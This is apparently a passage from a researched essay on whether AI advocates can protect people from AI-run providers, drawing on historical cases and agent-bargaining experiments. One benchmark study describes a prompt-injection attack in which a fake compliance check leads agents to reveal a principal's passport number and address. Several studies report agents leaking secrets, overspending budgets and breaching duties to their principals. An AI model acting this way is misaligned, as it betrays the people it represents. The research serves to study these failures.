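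The state could supply advocates instead. Sharp and colleagues worry that a single government-backed supplier would lock people in and weaken competition. It would also have its own conflict of interest whenever someone had a dispute with the state. If the town office wrongly stopped Ana's housing support, she would have to challenge the decision through a government-run advocate. Krier's vouchers would reduce this problem if she could spend hers on an independent advocate.

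### Who enforces the deal?

Even a loyal and brilliant advocate might win Ana an agreement that her provider then ignores. In another of Krier's examples, a delivery company's agent agrees to pay residents for driving a diesel truck down their street. If the company doesn't pay, he says, a court has to force it to. He wants a much smaller state, but one that still enforces contracts. Advocates make it cheaper to get a judgment, which helps a lot while officials still enforce judgments but very little once they stop.

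Technology could enforce some promises without officials. ARIA hopes a lender's agent will be able to prove that it has deleted a borrower's financial history. Krier suggests automated escrow, in which one side hands over money in advance and software releases it when the conditions are met. If Ana's provider had put a year of payments to her into escrow, it could not have cut them that year. But it would have agreed to this only while it still wanted something from her, and nothing would oblige it to refill the account. ARIA also worries that agents skilled in cryptography could use it to form cartels against people.

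The hardest case is a ruler, because no outside authority can enforce a ruler's promises. Krier takes this problem from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He replies that agents would put prices and deals on public record, making theft easier to see, and that automated audits would catch corruption. These measures could restrain a government that fears its voters, courts or lenders, but they would do little to restrain a ruler, or an AI system in a ruler's position, with no reason to fear any of them.

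## History: what happened when rulers stopped needing people

It is hard to sue a king who breaks his word, and some kings have needed little from their subjects. We can use their history to test the dependence condition, the claim that complaints work only on a ruler or provider that needs the people complaining. Because the evidence concerns governments, it applies mainly to an AI-run economy, though some lessons also apply to today's AI companies.

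### States that live on oil

A government that sells oil can fund itself without taxing its citizens much. Political scientists call this a rentier state, and some sum up its politics as "no representation without taxation," a reversal of the old slogan.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and checked whether oil exports, as a share of the economy, helped to predict its score five years later. Greater reliance on oil exports still predicted a lower score after he allowed for the earlier score, income, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. In his model, a state as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would lose 1.5 points as a result. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops didn't. The dependence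 condition predicts this contrast, because farming employs a lot of people and produces little income that a government can simply take.

Ross also looked for how oil might affect democracy. States that raised more of their revenue from personal and business taxes tended to become more democratic, and allowing for this reduced oil's apparent effect by 17%. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, though Ross found no sign that they had more soldiers relative to their workforce.

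He reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with its own past. This weakens his result, because oil countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) on this kind of comparison. Using data going back to 1800, they found no systematic tendency for oil or minerals to hold back democracy.

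Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis on the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that each side was partly right. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, so much of the long record can't show how oil affects democracy. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

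Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who got the oil money. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. If this is right, oil freed rulers from depending on their people mainly when the money reached the treasury. The same could be true of AI. A government that can't tax a foreign AI provider may need its citizens' taxes for longer, although the provider won't need those citizens at all.

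Smith and Waldner, however, argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the effect is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and Indonesia and Mexico, both major producers, gave up long-standing authoritarian rule at the end of the twentieth century. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy overall, but the link varied considerably by region and with countries' institutions.

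*Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) argues that the resource curse doesn't explain Guyana's political crisis, which began after ExxonMobil found vast offshore deposits in 2015 but before oil production had fully started. The government put off an election that the constitution required, then refused for five months to accept that it had lost. The paper blames winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided country, and politicians with little commitment to democracy. Its argument is persuasive for those years, but it can't show what decades of oil income will do, and oil already supplies over 37% of the government's revenue.

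Norway is the usual example of a country that had good institutions before it had oil income. When it began producing oil in 1973, it had a long democratic tradition, a competent civil service and many groups that could block an attempt to grab the money. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011), in *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway*, argue that this is why the income went largely into public services. Norway has expensive petrol and good hospitals, while politicians in many less democratic oil states buy off influential citizens with cheap petrol and neglect health care.

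This is encouraging for anyone who wants to bind AI providers early, but Norway's government never stopped needing its people's work. The share of adults in the labour force rose from about 65% in 1970 to 80% in 2006, partly because public childcare made it easier for women to take jobs. By Ross's figures, fuel exports in 1995 were worth 13% of Norway's economy and 46% of Kuwait's. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a large windfall, but nobody knows whether they would survive in a country where the government could do without its people's work.

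### Votes granted under threat

Nineteenth-century Europe offers a more hopeful precedent, because people there turned a temporary advantage over their rulers into a lasting one. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% by 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich elite gave power to people who would tax it in order to prevent a revolution, and that giving them money without the vote would not have been enough.

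The argument depends on how often the poor can threaten a revolt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they can do so in one year out of ten, and that the elite pays them 10 in each of those years. If each year's income is worth 95% as much to them as the previous year's, a payment now and the chance of more later are worth 29. A vote that brings them 10 every year is worth 200. If they expect to gain 105 from a revolution, the payments won't stop them but the vote will. If they can threaten a revolt in six years out of ten, the payments are worth 124, which is more than they expect from a revolution, so the elite can keep the peace without giving up any power.

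So the model implies that people who are always ready to revolt may get money, while people who rarely get the chance get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

As well as getting commitments early, as Mohseni advises, people should therefore ask an AI provider for control and not just money. Ana got a monthly payment but had no say over it. However, the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it, which was not always true. Italy, Germany, Austria, Spain and Portugal all moved away from democracy between the world wars. Similarly, a seat on a provider's board would be worth little if the provider could abolish the seat.

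*Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) tested the theory that fear of revolution leads rulers to extend the vote in European countries between 1820 and 1938. Fear is hard to measure, so the study used revolutions abroad as a proxy, reasoning that an uprising in Paris would alarm the government in Copenhagen and encourage its opponents. One more revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote and 75% higher odds of a major reform. A 4% chance of reform in a given year, for example, would become nearly 7%.

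Countries that were ready for reform might also have been more exposed to news of revolutions. Aidt and Jensen calculate that such hidden differences would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as everything they controlled for, including income, education and war, to explain the whole result. Politicians of the time sometimes gave the threat of revolution as their reason for reform. Lord Grey, who introduced the British reform of 1832, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

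The evidence that fear mattered is fairly strong, but the evidence for Acemoglu and Robinson's account of how it mattered is weaker. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, accept that the threat of violence helped extend the vote in Britain but question whether it was serious enough to persuade the elite by itself. Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2016), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, studied the local assemblies that Russia created in the 1860s. Peasants got fewer seats in districts where they had rebelled more often, as the model predicts. But the way money was later distributed did not fit the idea that seats worked as a promise of future redistribution.

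In Aidt and Jensen's own version of the model, the elite can also choose repression, and it prefers reform only if repression would cost more than democracy. This is the least reassuring part for an AI-run economy, because automation could make repression cheaper. Suppose democracy would cost the elite 10 a year, or 200 over time at the same discount rate. If putting down a revolt costs 300, the elite extends the vote. If automated policing cuts that to 50, it chooses repression, even though the people are just as angry and well organised as before.

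### East Germany, 1989

East Germans had no free elections and, after the regime built the Berlin Wall in 1961, almost no way out. More than two and a half million people had left in the previous twelve years. Afterwards, the government still used exit to reduce dissent, expelling some of its critics and letting West Germany buy the freedom of more than 30,000 political prisoners. This fits Hirschman's account of the Nigerian railway, since the people most likely to make trouble were the ones who left.

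In September 1989, Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and tens of thousands did. Protest at home grew, though it should have faded if exit drains voice. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police let them. The country's leader, Erich Honecker, fell nine days later, the Wall opened on 9 November, and East Germans voted in a free election the following March.

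Hirschman changed his mind about East Germany. In a 1993 essay, *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, he argued that exit and voice had worked together to bring the regime down. The departures showed those who remained how widespread the discontent was and how little the government could do about it. In Leipzig, some protesters shouted that they wanted to leave, while others shouted that they were staying, which was a greater threat to the government at that point.

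In *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action* (2003), the sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared different parts of East Germany and found that protest rose with emigration up to a point, then fell. A few departures showed others that something was wrong, but when too many people left, they took with them the friendships and networks that protest needs. This fits poorly with Schoppa's expectation that voice is weakest when leaving is neither easy nor impossible, though he was writing about how leaders respond, while Pfaff and Kim measured how much people protested.

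The exit-and-voice game correctly predicts the outcome, in which a government that needed its workers gave way after a credible exit appeared. It fits the timing less well. In early October the regime closed the border with Czechoslovakia, the last country its citizens could visit without a visa, and the biggest marches came after that. Anger at being shut in again probably brought more people onto the streets, as Schoppa would expect. So much happened within a few weeks that one country's history isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

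The East German regime had also lost the Soviet protection that had let it ignore its people. Soviet tanks crushed an uprising there in 1953, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers in their barracks. A provider that looks independent of its customers may likewise depend on an investor or a government that could withdraw its support.

The case suggests that a visible wave of departures from an AI company today can embolden the customers who stay. But both groups need somewhere to go. West Germany treated East Germans as citizens and helped them when they arrived. In an AI-run economy, Ana's provider might be glad to see her leave, and other providers might not want her either.

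### Treaties with a weakening party

American Indian nations had land that the United States badly wanted, and they had written agreements about it. In *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, Arthur Spirling (2012) used a computer to compare the wording of almost 600 of these agreements, signed between the Revolutionary War and the early twentieth century. He placed them on a scale by how similar their texts were, and found that they differed mainly in how harsh their terms were for giving up land and resources.

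The terms of agreements between the United States and Indian tribes got steadily worse for the tribes over the nineteenth century. Historians have paid much attention to Congress's decision in 1871 to end the president's power to make treaties with the tribes, but Spirling found that it had little effect on the terms. The growing economic and military power of the United States better explained why the terms worsened.

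This is roughly what the dependence condition predicts. In the 1790s the United States was weak and Indian nations could ally themselves with Britain or Spain, so a treaty of friendship was worth paying for. After the War of 1812 that alternative largely disappeared and the Indians' friendship became less valuable, while settlers and later the railways made their land more valuable. Spirling's measure probably understates the decline, because it captures what the treaties promised, and the United States broke many of those promises.

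Sometimes the other side also chose who would sign. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the nation's land in the East without authority from the Cherokee government, and the U.S. Senate ratified it anyway. An AI advocate would create the same danger if a provider could pick whichever advocate it found easiest to deal with.

Courts did little to help at the time. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia kept taking control of the land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to protect the Cherokee. In 1838 soldiers began driving about 16,000 of them west, and perhaps a quarter died. In 1903 the court held that Congress could break Indian treaties whenever it chose.

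But the treaties kept some legal force. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that agreements from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to up to half the harvestable salmon, and the Supreme Court largely upheld the ruling. In 1980 the Court confirmed an award of more than 100 million dollars to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the government had taken in 1877. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land. In 2020 the Court held that a large part of eastern Oklahoma was still a Creek reservation for the purposes of criminal law.

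The United States still didn't need the tribes, but they had organised and found lawyers, and the country's judges had become more willing to take its old promises seriously. This is a reason to get a provider's promises in writing, even if nobody can enforce them yet. It depends on the stronger side keeping courts that can rule against it, and then obeying them. It is also very slow. The Sioux waited 103 years for an offer they didn't want, and Ana needs help before her rent is due next month.

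### The people who carried out the orders

All these rulers, even those with oil wealth, needed people to carry out repression. Ross notes that Iran spent much of its oil wealth on the military before the 1979 revolution. But the shah still needed workers to pump the oil, and in late 1978 their strike cut production to a fraction of its normal level. He also needed soldiers, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral.

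The same thing happened on a smaller scale in East Germany. Some members of the factory militias failed to report for duty in Leipzig. On the night the Wall opened, a confused official announcement sent crowds to the crossings in Berlin. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at Bornholmer Strasse, could not get clear instructions. He had armed men, but he opened the gate to the growing crowd.

Human enforcers can refuse an order, but they don't always, and a refusal doesn't always stop the order. The soldiers who removed the Cherokee obeyed. A few months before the Leipzig march, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and the government found other commanders who would. An order is more likely to fail when the enforcers have friends in the crowd, which is one reason rulers often bring in troops from somewhere else.

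Today's AI companies have employees who can refuse, leak documents or resign. A provider run by AI systems might have none. The AI systems might refuse instead, if their designers had trained them to, but copies of the same model, given the same order, are likely to make the same choice. If each of a thousand human officers has an independent 1% chance of refusing an order, about ten will refuse, and the others will see them do it.

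## Experiments: how well AI agents bargain for people

Suppose Ana's advocate convinces her provider that she will leave unless it restores her 300 dollars a month. Her business is worth only 50 dollars to the provider, so it would give back at most that much to keep her, and no negotiator, however skilled, could get her the other 250 by threatening to leave. If she would rather leave than accept less than 100, she and the provider cannot reach a deal.

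How much two parties depend on each other determines how wide a range of deals both prefer to no deal, and their bargaining skill determines where in that range they end up. Researchers have measured the bargaining skill of AI agents in several ways, but the other side in their tests generally stood to gain from a deal. The results therefore apply to today's companies and to people who still have something those companies want. They can't show what an agent would achieve against a provider that needs nothing from its customers.

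### A market in an office

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let its AI model, Claude, buy and sell belongings for them. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and on what terms. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents haggled with one another on Slack, an office messaging service, without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

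Anthropic also ran the market three more times without exchanging any goods. In the real market and one of the reruns, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. By comparing the same items across runs, Anthropic estimated that a seller got $2.68 more with Opus than with Haiku, and that a buyer paid $2.45 less. Each gap was around an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent, but only $38 to the same buyer when Haiku was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

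The comparison of identical items is a better guide than average prices, which cover different goods. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a larger gap than for identical items.

The people with the worse agent mostly didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. That split could easily be chance, or reflect a modest preference that the experiment was too small to confirm.

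Participants saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, far more than a customer would normally see. Krier's hope that users will abandon bad agents therefore looks optimistic.

People also couldn't make up for a weaker model by telling it to be tough. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also told Claude to ask for about $26 more. Once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the instruction had no significant effect for sellers, and it didn't help buyers either. Claude could follow instructions about style. When one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent kept up that persona throughout the market.

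The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues they would see the next day, and one asked not to come across as a haggler. Nobody had a reason to trick the other agents, and the price gaps might be wider in a market where somebody did.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (September 2026), suggests that understanding what a person wants is harder for an AI agent than bargaining. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books, aiming to get each person one they would enjoy. To test how well the agents understood people's tastes, Anthropic asked each person to rank ten books and compared that ranking with their agent's. The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as the person did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

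Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and that may be right, but people could still end up with many books they don't want. The market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their principals. In the earlier experiment, an agent had similarly bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The new experiment also confirmed that the choice of model affected negotiations more than the instructions did.

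### Unequal agents and expensive mistakes

Anthropic sells both Opus and Haiku, so it has an interest in showing that its better model is worth having. But Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found the same kind of gap among models from other companies. They made nine models haggle in pairs over real products, from electronics to cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its principal's budget. The budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, where the right outcome was no sale.

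Two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger bargainers, settled 6.1% below the retail price on average. The much weaker GPT-3.5 got a discount of only 3.0% when buying from DeepSeek-R1, but gave it a discount of 17.4% when selling. Across three weak models, buyers paid roughly 2% more than in an even match, and sellers took in about 9.5% less.

Those money figures come from only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and the average payment was over $1.4 million, so expensive houses probably dominate them. But the discounts show the same pattern. The best and worst buyers got discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while the choice of seller changed the discount by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

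If this holds in real markets, a company gains more from a better agent than its customers gain from theirs. It would also be bad for people who sell for a living, such as freelancers. But the set-up may explain part of the difference, because sellers had a retail price to defend and only they knew the cost. In the office market, where a used bike had no official price, the better model was worth about the same to buyers and sellers.

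Weak agents also made mistakes that a careful person wouldn't. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, exceeded its user's budget in almost 12% of cases. Being good at bargaining evidently didn't ensure that an agent stayed within budget. OpenAI's o3 won the biggest discounts of any buyer, yet it overspent in nearly 3% of cases, far more often than the less capable GPT-4o-mini.

Some buyers paid more than the retail price, often after the seller had asked about their budget. Zhu and colleagues had told the buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many readily did. If a laptop cost $1,000 and the buyer revealed a budget of $1,200, the seller would start aiming for $1,200.

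Buyers with more money also bargained less. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the most generous budget than at the tightest. Part of the gap is arithmetic, since a buyer with only $900 can't buy a $1,000 laptop without a discount. But buyers who could afford the retail price also tended to accept any offer within their budget, although they were told to get the lowest price they could.

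All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones will surely make fewer of these mistakes. The gap between strong and weak agents may last longer than the mistakes, because a company can upgrade its agent too.

### What a shopping agent gives away

An agent that knows more about the person it bargains for can represent her better, but it can also reveal more about her. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested whether a seller could work out how much a person would pay just by watching how her agent shopped.

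In 720 conversations with a seller, they had a buyer agent shop for wireless headphones on behalf of invented customers, whose maximum prices ranged from $50 to $500. Half the time they gave the agent a description of the customer but no budget, such as a consultant who travelled a lot and needed strong noise cancellation for long flights. Otherwise they gave it the exact budget and told it to keep that strictly confidential. A separate model then read each conversation and guessed the customer's maximum.

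For each extra dollar in the true maximum, the guesses rose by about a dollar with the descriptions but only 21 cents with the secret budgets. Individual guesses were still fairly rough, missing by $48 on average with a description and $92 with a secret budget.

Hiding the personal details barely helped. When Alavi and Nozari removed every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations, the guesses still rose by 93 cents for each dollar. The clues were in the agent's behaviour. An agent shopping for a poor student dwelt on a $40 difference in price, and one shopping for a music enthusiast asked about the features enthusiasts care about. The agent was doing what its customer would want, so an instruction to keep secrets wouldn't have prevented it from revealing these clues.

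The experiment probably exaggerates how much a real person would reveal. Alavi and Nozari wrote each description to suggest a particular price level, and the second model only had to recognise the type. Real consultants vary in what they would pay, for example because some are saving for a house. A seller would learn what similar people tend to pay, which is still useful to a company with thousands of customers, but it wouldn't know what any one of them would pay.

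A person could reduce the leak by telling her agent less about herself, but she might then end up with a second snowboard. Alavi and Nozari suggest other defences, such as sending requests through an intermediary that hides who is asking, but these also make the service less personal. None of these defences would help Ana much against her own provider, which has her tax returns and years of her medical questions.

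### Measuring loyalty

An agent can get a good price and still be disloyal, for example by revealing its principal's passport number or accepting an offer she had told it to check with her first. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) bases its test on the duties that American law imposes on human agents. An agent must not accept terms worse than its principal's reservation value, or walk-away point. It must ask her before doing anything she hasn't authorised, and it must keep her secrets. Liu counts an episode as a faithful success only if the agent fulfils all three duties and reaches the correct outcome, which is usually an agreement but sometimes a refusal.

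The test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 1,764 scenarios. Liu wrote 252 situations, such as refund disputes, hospital bills and the sale of a bicycle, and paired each with seven tactics the other side might use. The other side follows a fixed script, so every agent faces the same opponent. A simulated principal answers when the agent asks permission, and in 30% of situations she raises her minimum partway through.

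Liu tested 17 open-weight models on 1,435 of these scenarios. Faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%. A version of Google's Gemma 4 did best, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 38%, and four models scored 8% or less. A simple rule-following program scored 92%, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios worked. Most scenarios therefore didn't require brilliance, and an agent could do well by sharing the right evidence, asking permission and keeping quiet about everything else.

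The models reached 13,755 agreements in total, and 48% of these breached at least one duty. The rate ranged from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. Some agreements that breached a duty still got a reasonably good price, so a principal who looked only at the result would have been pleased.

#### The price of one sentence

The commonest failure was to reveal the reservation value. Suppose a tenant wants her deposit back and would go to court rather than accept less than 400 dollars. A good agent with the right receipts could get 900 out of the landlord. Liu measures the surplus, which is the share of that 500-dollar gap that the agent wins for her:

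surplus = (amount agreed − reservation value) / (best achievable amount − reservation value)

The tenant's surplus is 0 if she gets 400 dollars and 1 if she gets 900. The rule-following program averaged 0.70, which would bring her 750 dollars. Liu then added one sentence to the program's messages that stated the reservation value, and left the rest of its strategy unchanged. The average surplus fell to 0.00, which would leave the tenant with 400 dollars, 350 less than before.

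The fall is so complete because Liu scripted the other side to offer exactly the reservation value whenever it detects that value in a message, and to refuse to go higher. Liu acknowledges that this is harsher than current AI opponents, which often fail to use such information. It is a worst case, but a company could program it without much difficulty.

Liu also inserted the sentence into the messages of two language models. Their average surplus fell from 0.19 and 0.10 to roughly zero, a smaller loss than the program's, mainly because they had started with less surplus. Without the inserted sentence, the 17 models revealed the reservation value in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model.

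In one dispute between a customer and an internet company, the company's side offered a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165, then warned that the customer would make a formal complaint unless she got at least $145. They settled on $145. The threat was sensible, but the agent revealed in the same sentence the least the company could pay to avoid a complaint.

#### Tricks and stonewalling

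Liu's scripted opponents also tried to give the agents orders, a trick called prompt injection. One opponent's message contained a fake compliance check requiring the customer's passport number and home address, and the agent supplied both. Depending on the model, agents obeyed such instructions in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained them. This tactic reduced faithful success by 12 percentage points on average, more than any other. False deadlines and invented company policies had little effect.

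Stonewalling matters more for someone in Ana's position. In some scenarios a company claimed that its offer was final and that nobody could hear an appeal, though someone always could. The agents appealed in only 56% of these cases. An advocate can make complaining easier, but that helps little if it accepts a company's refusal as final.

Liu tried warnings and safeguards on one model, and they didn't help much. A checklist of the model's duties made no significant difference. Software that blocked unauthorised agreements stopped nearly all of them, but it didn't stop the model from revealing secrets in its messages. Another set of instructions reduced breaches but also cut the share of negotiations ending in agreement from 59% to 26%.

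These results matter for Kapoor and colleagues' proposal for independent advocates. Such advocates would probably run on open-weight models, so they might be worse at the job than those a big company rents out. Liu's results can't show how much worse, because Liu tested no leading commercial models and turned off or limited the reasoning that many of the 17 tested models can do before they answer.

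In a tenth of the scenarios, no acceptable agreement was possible and the agent passed by walking away. These scenarios are the closest the benchmark comes to Ana's dispute, but if her advocate passed by walking away, her payment would still be a third smaller.

### What happens when sellers respond

An assistant that saves one person money may not do the same for a million people, because companies will notice and change their prices. They may also recover the money from people who have no assistant. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car-rental market to find out how much of the saving would remain.

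Language models played the renters, their assistants and the managers of six rental companies. The companies charged about $70 a day for a car that cost them $80 to rent out, and made up the difference with two fees. The first was a charge of up to $15 for returning the car without enough petrol, which only the renter could avoid, by driving to the pump. The second was for an extra of up to $12 that was already ticked on the booking form, and the company billed it unless someone cancelled online before a deadline buried in the contract.

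Half of the 200 renters got an assistant that could cancel the extra for them. Huang and Xiao followed a fixed group from the other half to see whether they paid more.

#### Freezing the sellers

Huang and Xiao used a simulation to isolate the effect of sellers' reactions, which is hard to do in a real market because nobody can run the same month twice. They let each market run for a while without assistants, saved it, and then continued it in several versions with the same renters and the same random events. In one version, nobody got an assistant. In another, half the renters got one, but the companies had to keep their old prices and fees. In a third, the companies could respond.

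With the companies' behavior held fixed, renters with assistants spent $13.7 a day less than the same renters did without them. The saving fell to $8.7 when the companies could respond. An experiment with a few early users might find the first figure, which would overstate the lasting benefit by more than half.

About $5.0 of the remaining $8.7 came from lower rental bills. The other $3.7 came from sparing renters the $120 they had to spend on taxis when they failed to book a car, which happened on about 15% of days without an assistant and almost never with one. Huang and Xiao warn that these failures came from a language model not finishing its task, and that real people may be better at booking cars. The $5.0 saving is therefore probably more likely than the $3.7 to apply to human customers.

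The simulated renters seem to have benefited more from a concrete plan than from reading the contract. They looked at the terms on more than 80% of days, whereas a study of real shoppers found that at most 1% opened a software licence. Yet without an assistant, they cancelled the extra in time on only 36% of rentals. That figure rose to 93% with an assistant that could only give advice, and to 97% with one that could cancel it for them.

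#### Who paid for the savings?

Economists have good reason to worry that assistants will hurt people who don't have them. When some customers pay a hidden fee, the company can afford a lower advertised price for everyone, including those who avoid the fee. If assistants help half the customers avoid it, the advertised price has to rise, and the other half pay both the higher price and the fee. A simpler version of the market, with fixed rules in place of the language models, predicted that people without assistants would pay $3.6 more a day.

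In the full simulation, the companies raised their daily rate by about $4.4, but they reduced their fees, and some dropped them altogether, which helped everyone. Overall, people without assistants paid $0.4 a day more, with a margin of error of about $0.9, so Huang and Xiao found no detectable burden on them.

That result is not firmly settled. It pools 30 simulated markets: in the first ten, people without assistants paid about $1.7 more, just outside the margin of error, and in the next twenty they paid about $0.3 less. The result also depends on which model ran the companies. When Huang and Xiao used a different model, the companies charged no fees 87% of the time. Managers might differ just as much in how they respond to real assistants.

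#### Please call during office hours

The companies in the simulation could also make cancellation harder by requiring a phone call, adding a test to block automated visitors, or sending the customer through a confusing series of confirmation pages. When a company accepted cancellations only by phone, renters with an assistant canceled in time on 13% of rentals. They did much worse than renters who had no assistant but could cancel online.

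This is an easy way for a company to undo what advocates are supposed to achieve. In the case of the unlawful 2-dollar charge, requiring customers to phone in person could bring back most of the trouble that agents had removed. An assistant that can make phone calls might get around this requirement, but the company could then insist on speaking to the account holder.

Hardly any companies in the main simulation used these obstacles. Companies that disclosed their fees and let people cancel freely could display a badge, and most companies wanted one because renters valued it at about $6.5. But these renters read the terms almost every day, which made them unusually good at rewarding honesty. In a variation where the renters were simple programs that didn't read the terms, companies obstructed cancellation about half the time. People without assistants paid about $5.6 a day more in that variation,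 although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

Human customers read so little that the variation may be the better guide to how companies would treat them. Even in the variation, each company had five rivals and needed people to rent its cars. Ana's provider also runs the only channel through which the town office accepts her forms, so losing a badge would hurt it less.

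## Experiments: do AI agents punish, check or collude with one another?

When a provider cheats Ana, other AIs will shun it only if they learn of the breach, see it as a warning to themselves and gain from responding. Researchers have tested parts of this by having language models play simple games for points. The models deal only with one another, so the results are mostly relevant to an economy run by AIs. The pricing experiments are also relevant to today's companies that let software set their prices.

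### What a known record changes

Current models don't cooperate by default when they would do better by cheating. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. When the models played each game only once, the newer ones almost always defected.

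The models' average payoff in one-off games was 7%, on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Playing the same partner repeatedly raised it to 59%. It was 32% when partners changed every round but could see one another's recent moves, which is closer to what Ana needs. It was only 23% when the record also showed how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, although that information should help an agent tell a cheat from someone punishing a cheat.

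The models did respond to bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record at all. An agent loses little by cheating if others would treat it only slightly better with a good reputation than with a bad one.

Letting victims describe what happened may work much better. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, used a donation game in which one agent can give something up to bring another a larger benefit. No two agents meet twice, so nobody can repay a gift directly. Giving can still pay if others hear about it and

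d ≥ c/b

where c is the cost of a gift to the donor, b is its value to the recipient and d is the discount factor. If a gift costs 1 and is worth 4, agents need only value the next period's income at a quarter of the current period's.

Four of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They never gave anything when only the donor and the recipient knew what the donor had done, but they gave between 69% and 100% of the time when each recipient could post a message to everyone about the donor's behaviour. Agents also gave less and less to a player programmed to keep everything. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents shared an understanding of what the numbers meant.

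The reasoning models mostly refused to give when the game had a fixed end, even with the messages. As game theory predicts, they protected their reputation only while it could benefit them. The players take turns as donor and recipient, so the others might later meet an agent that posts a complaint. Ana, by contrast, would be complaining to AIs that don't expect to need anything from her.

An older experiment suggests that small differences at the start can determine which custom a group adopts. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave 12 agents 10 units each and doubled whatever a donor gave away. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six newcomers wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. The process ran for ten generations. Groups running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet built up cooperation in three of five runs,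 while GPT-4o groups got poorer over the generations in all five. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away on average at least 50% of what it had, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern fits the theory that shunning cheats and tolerating them can both become stable customs.

### Paying to punish

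An agent may lose nothing by shunning a cheat, but it does lose something by punishing in other ways. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would punish at a loss to themselves in a public goods game. Seven agents each got 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven put in everything, each got 32. But an agent got back only about 0.23 of each token it put in, so it did best by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in.

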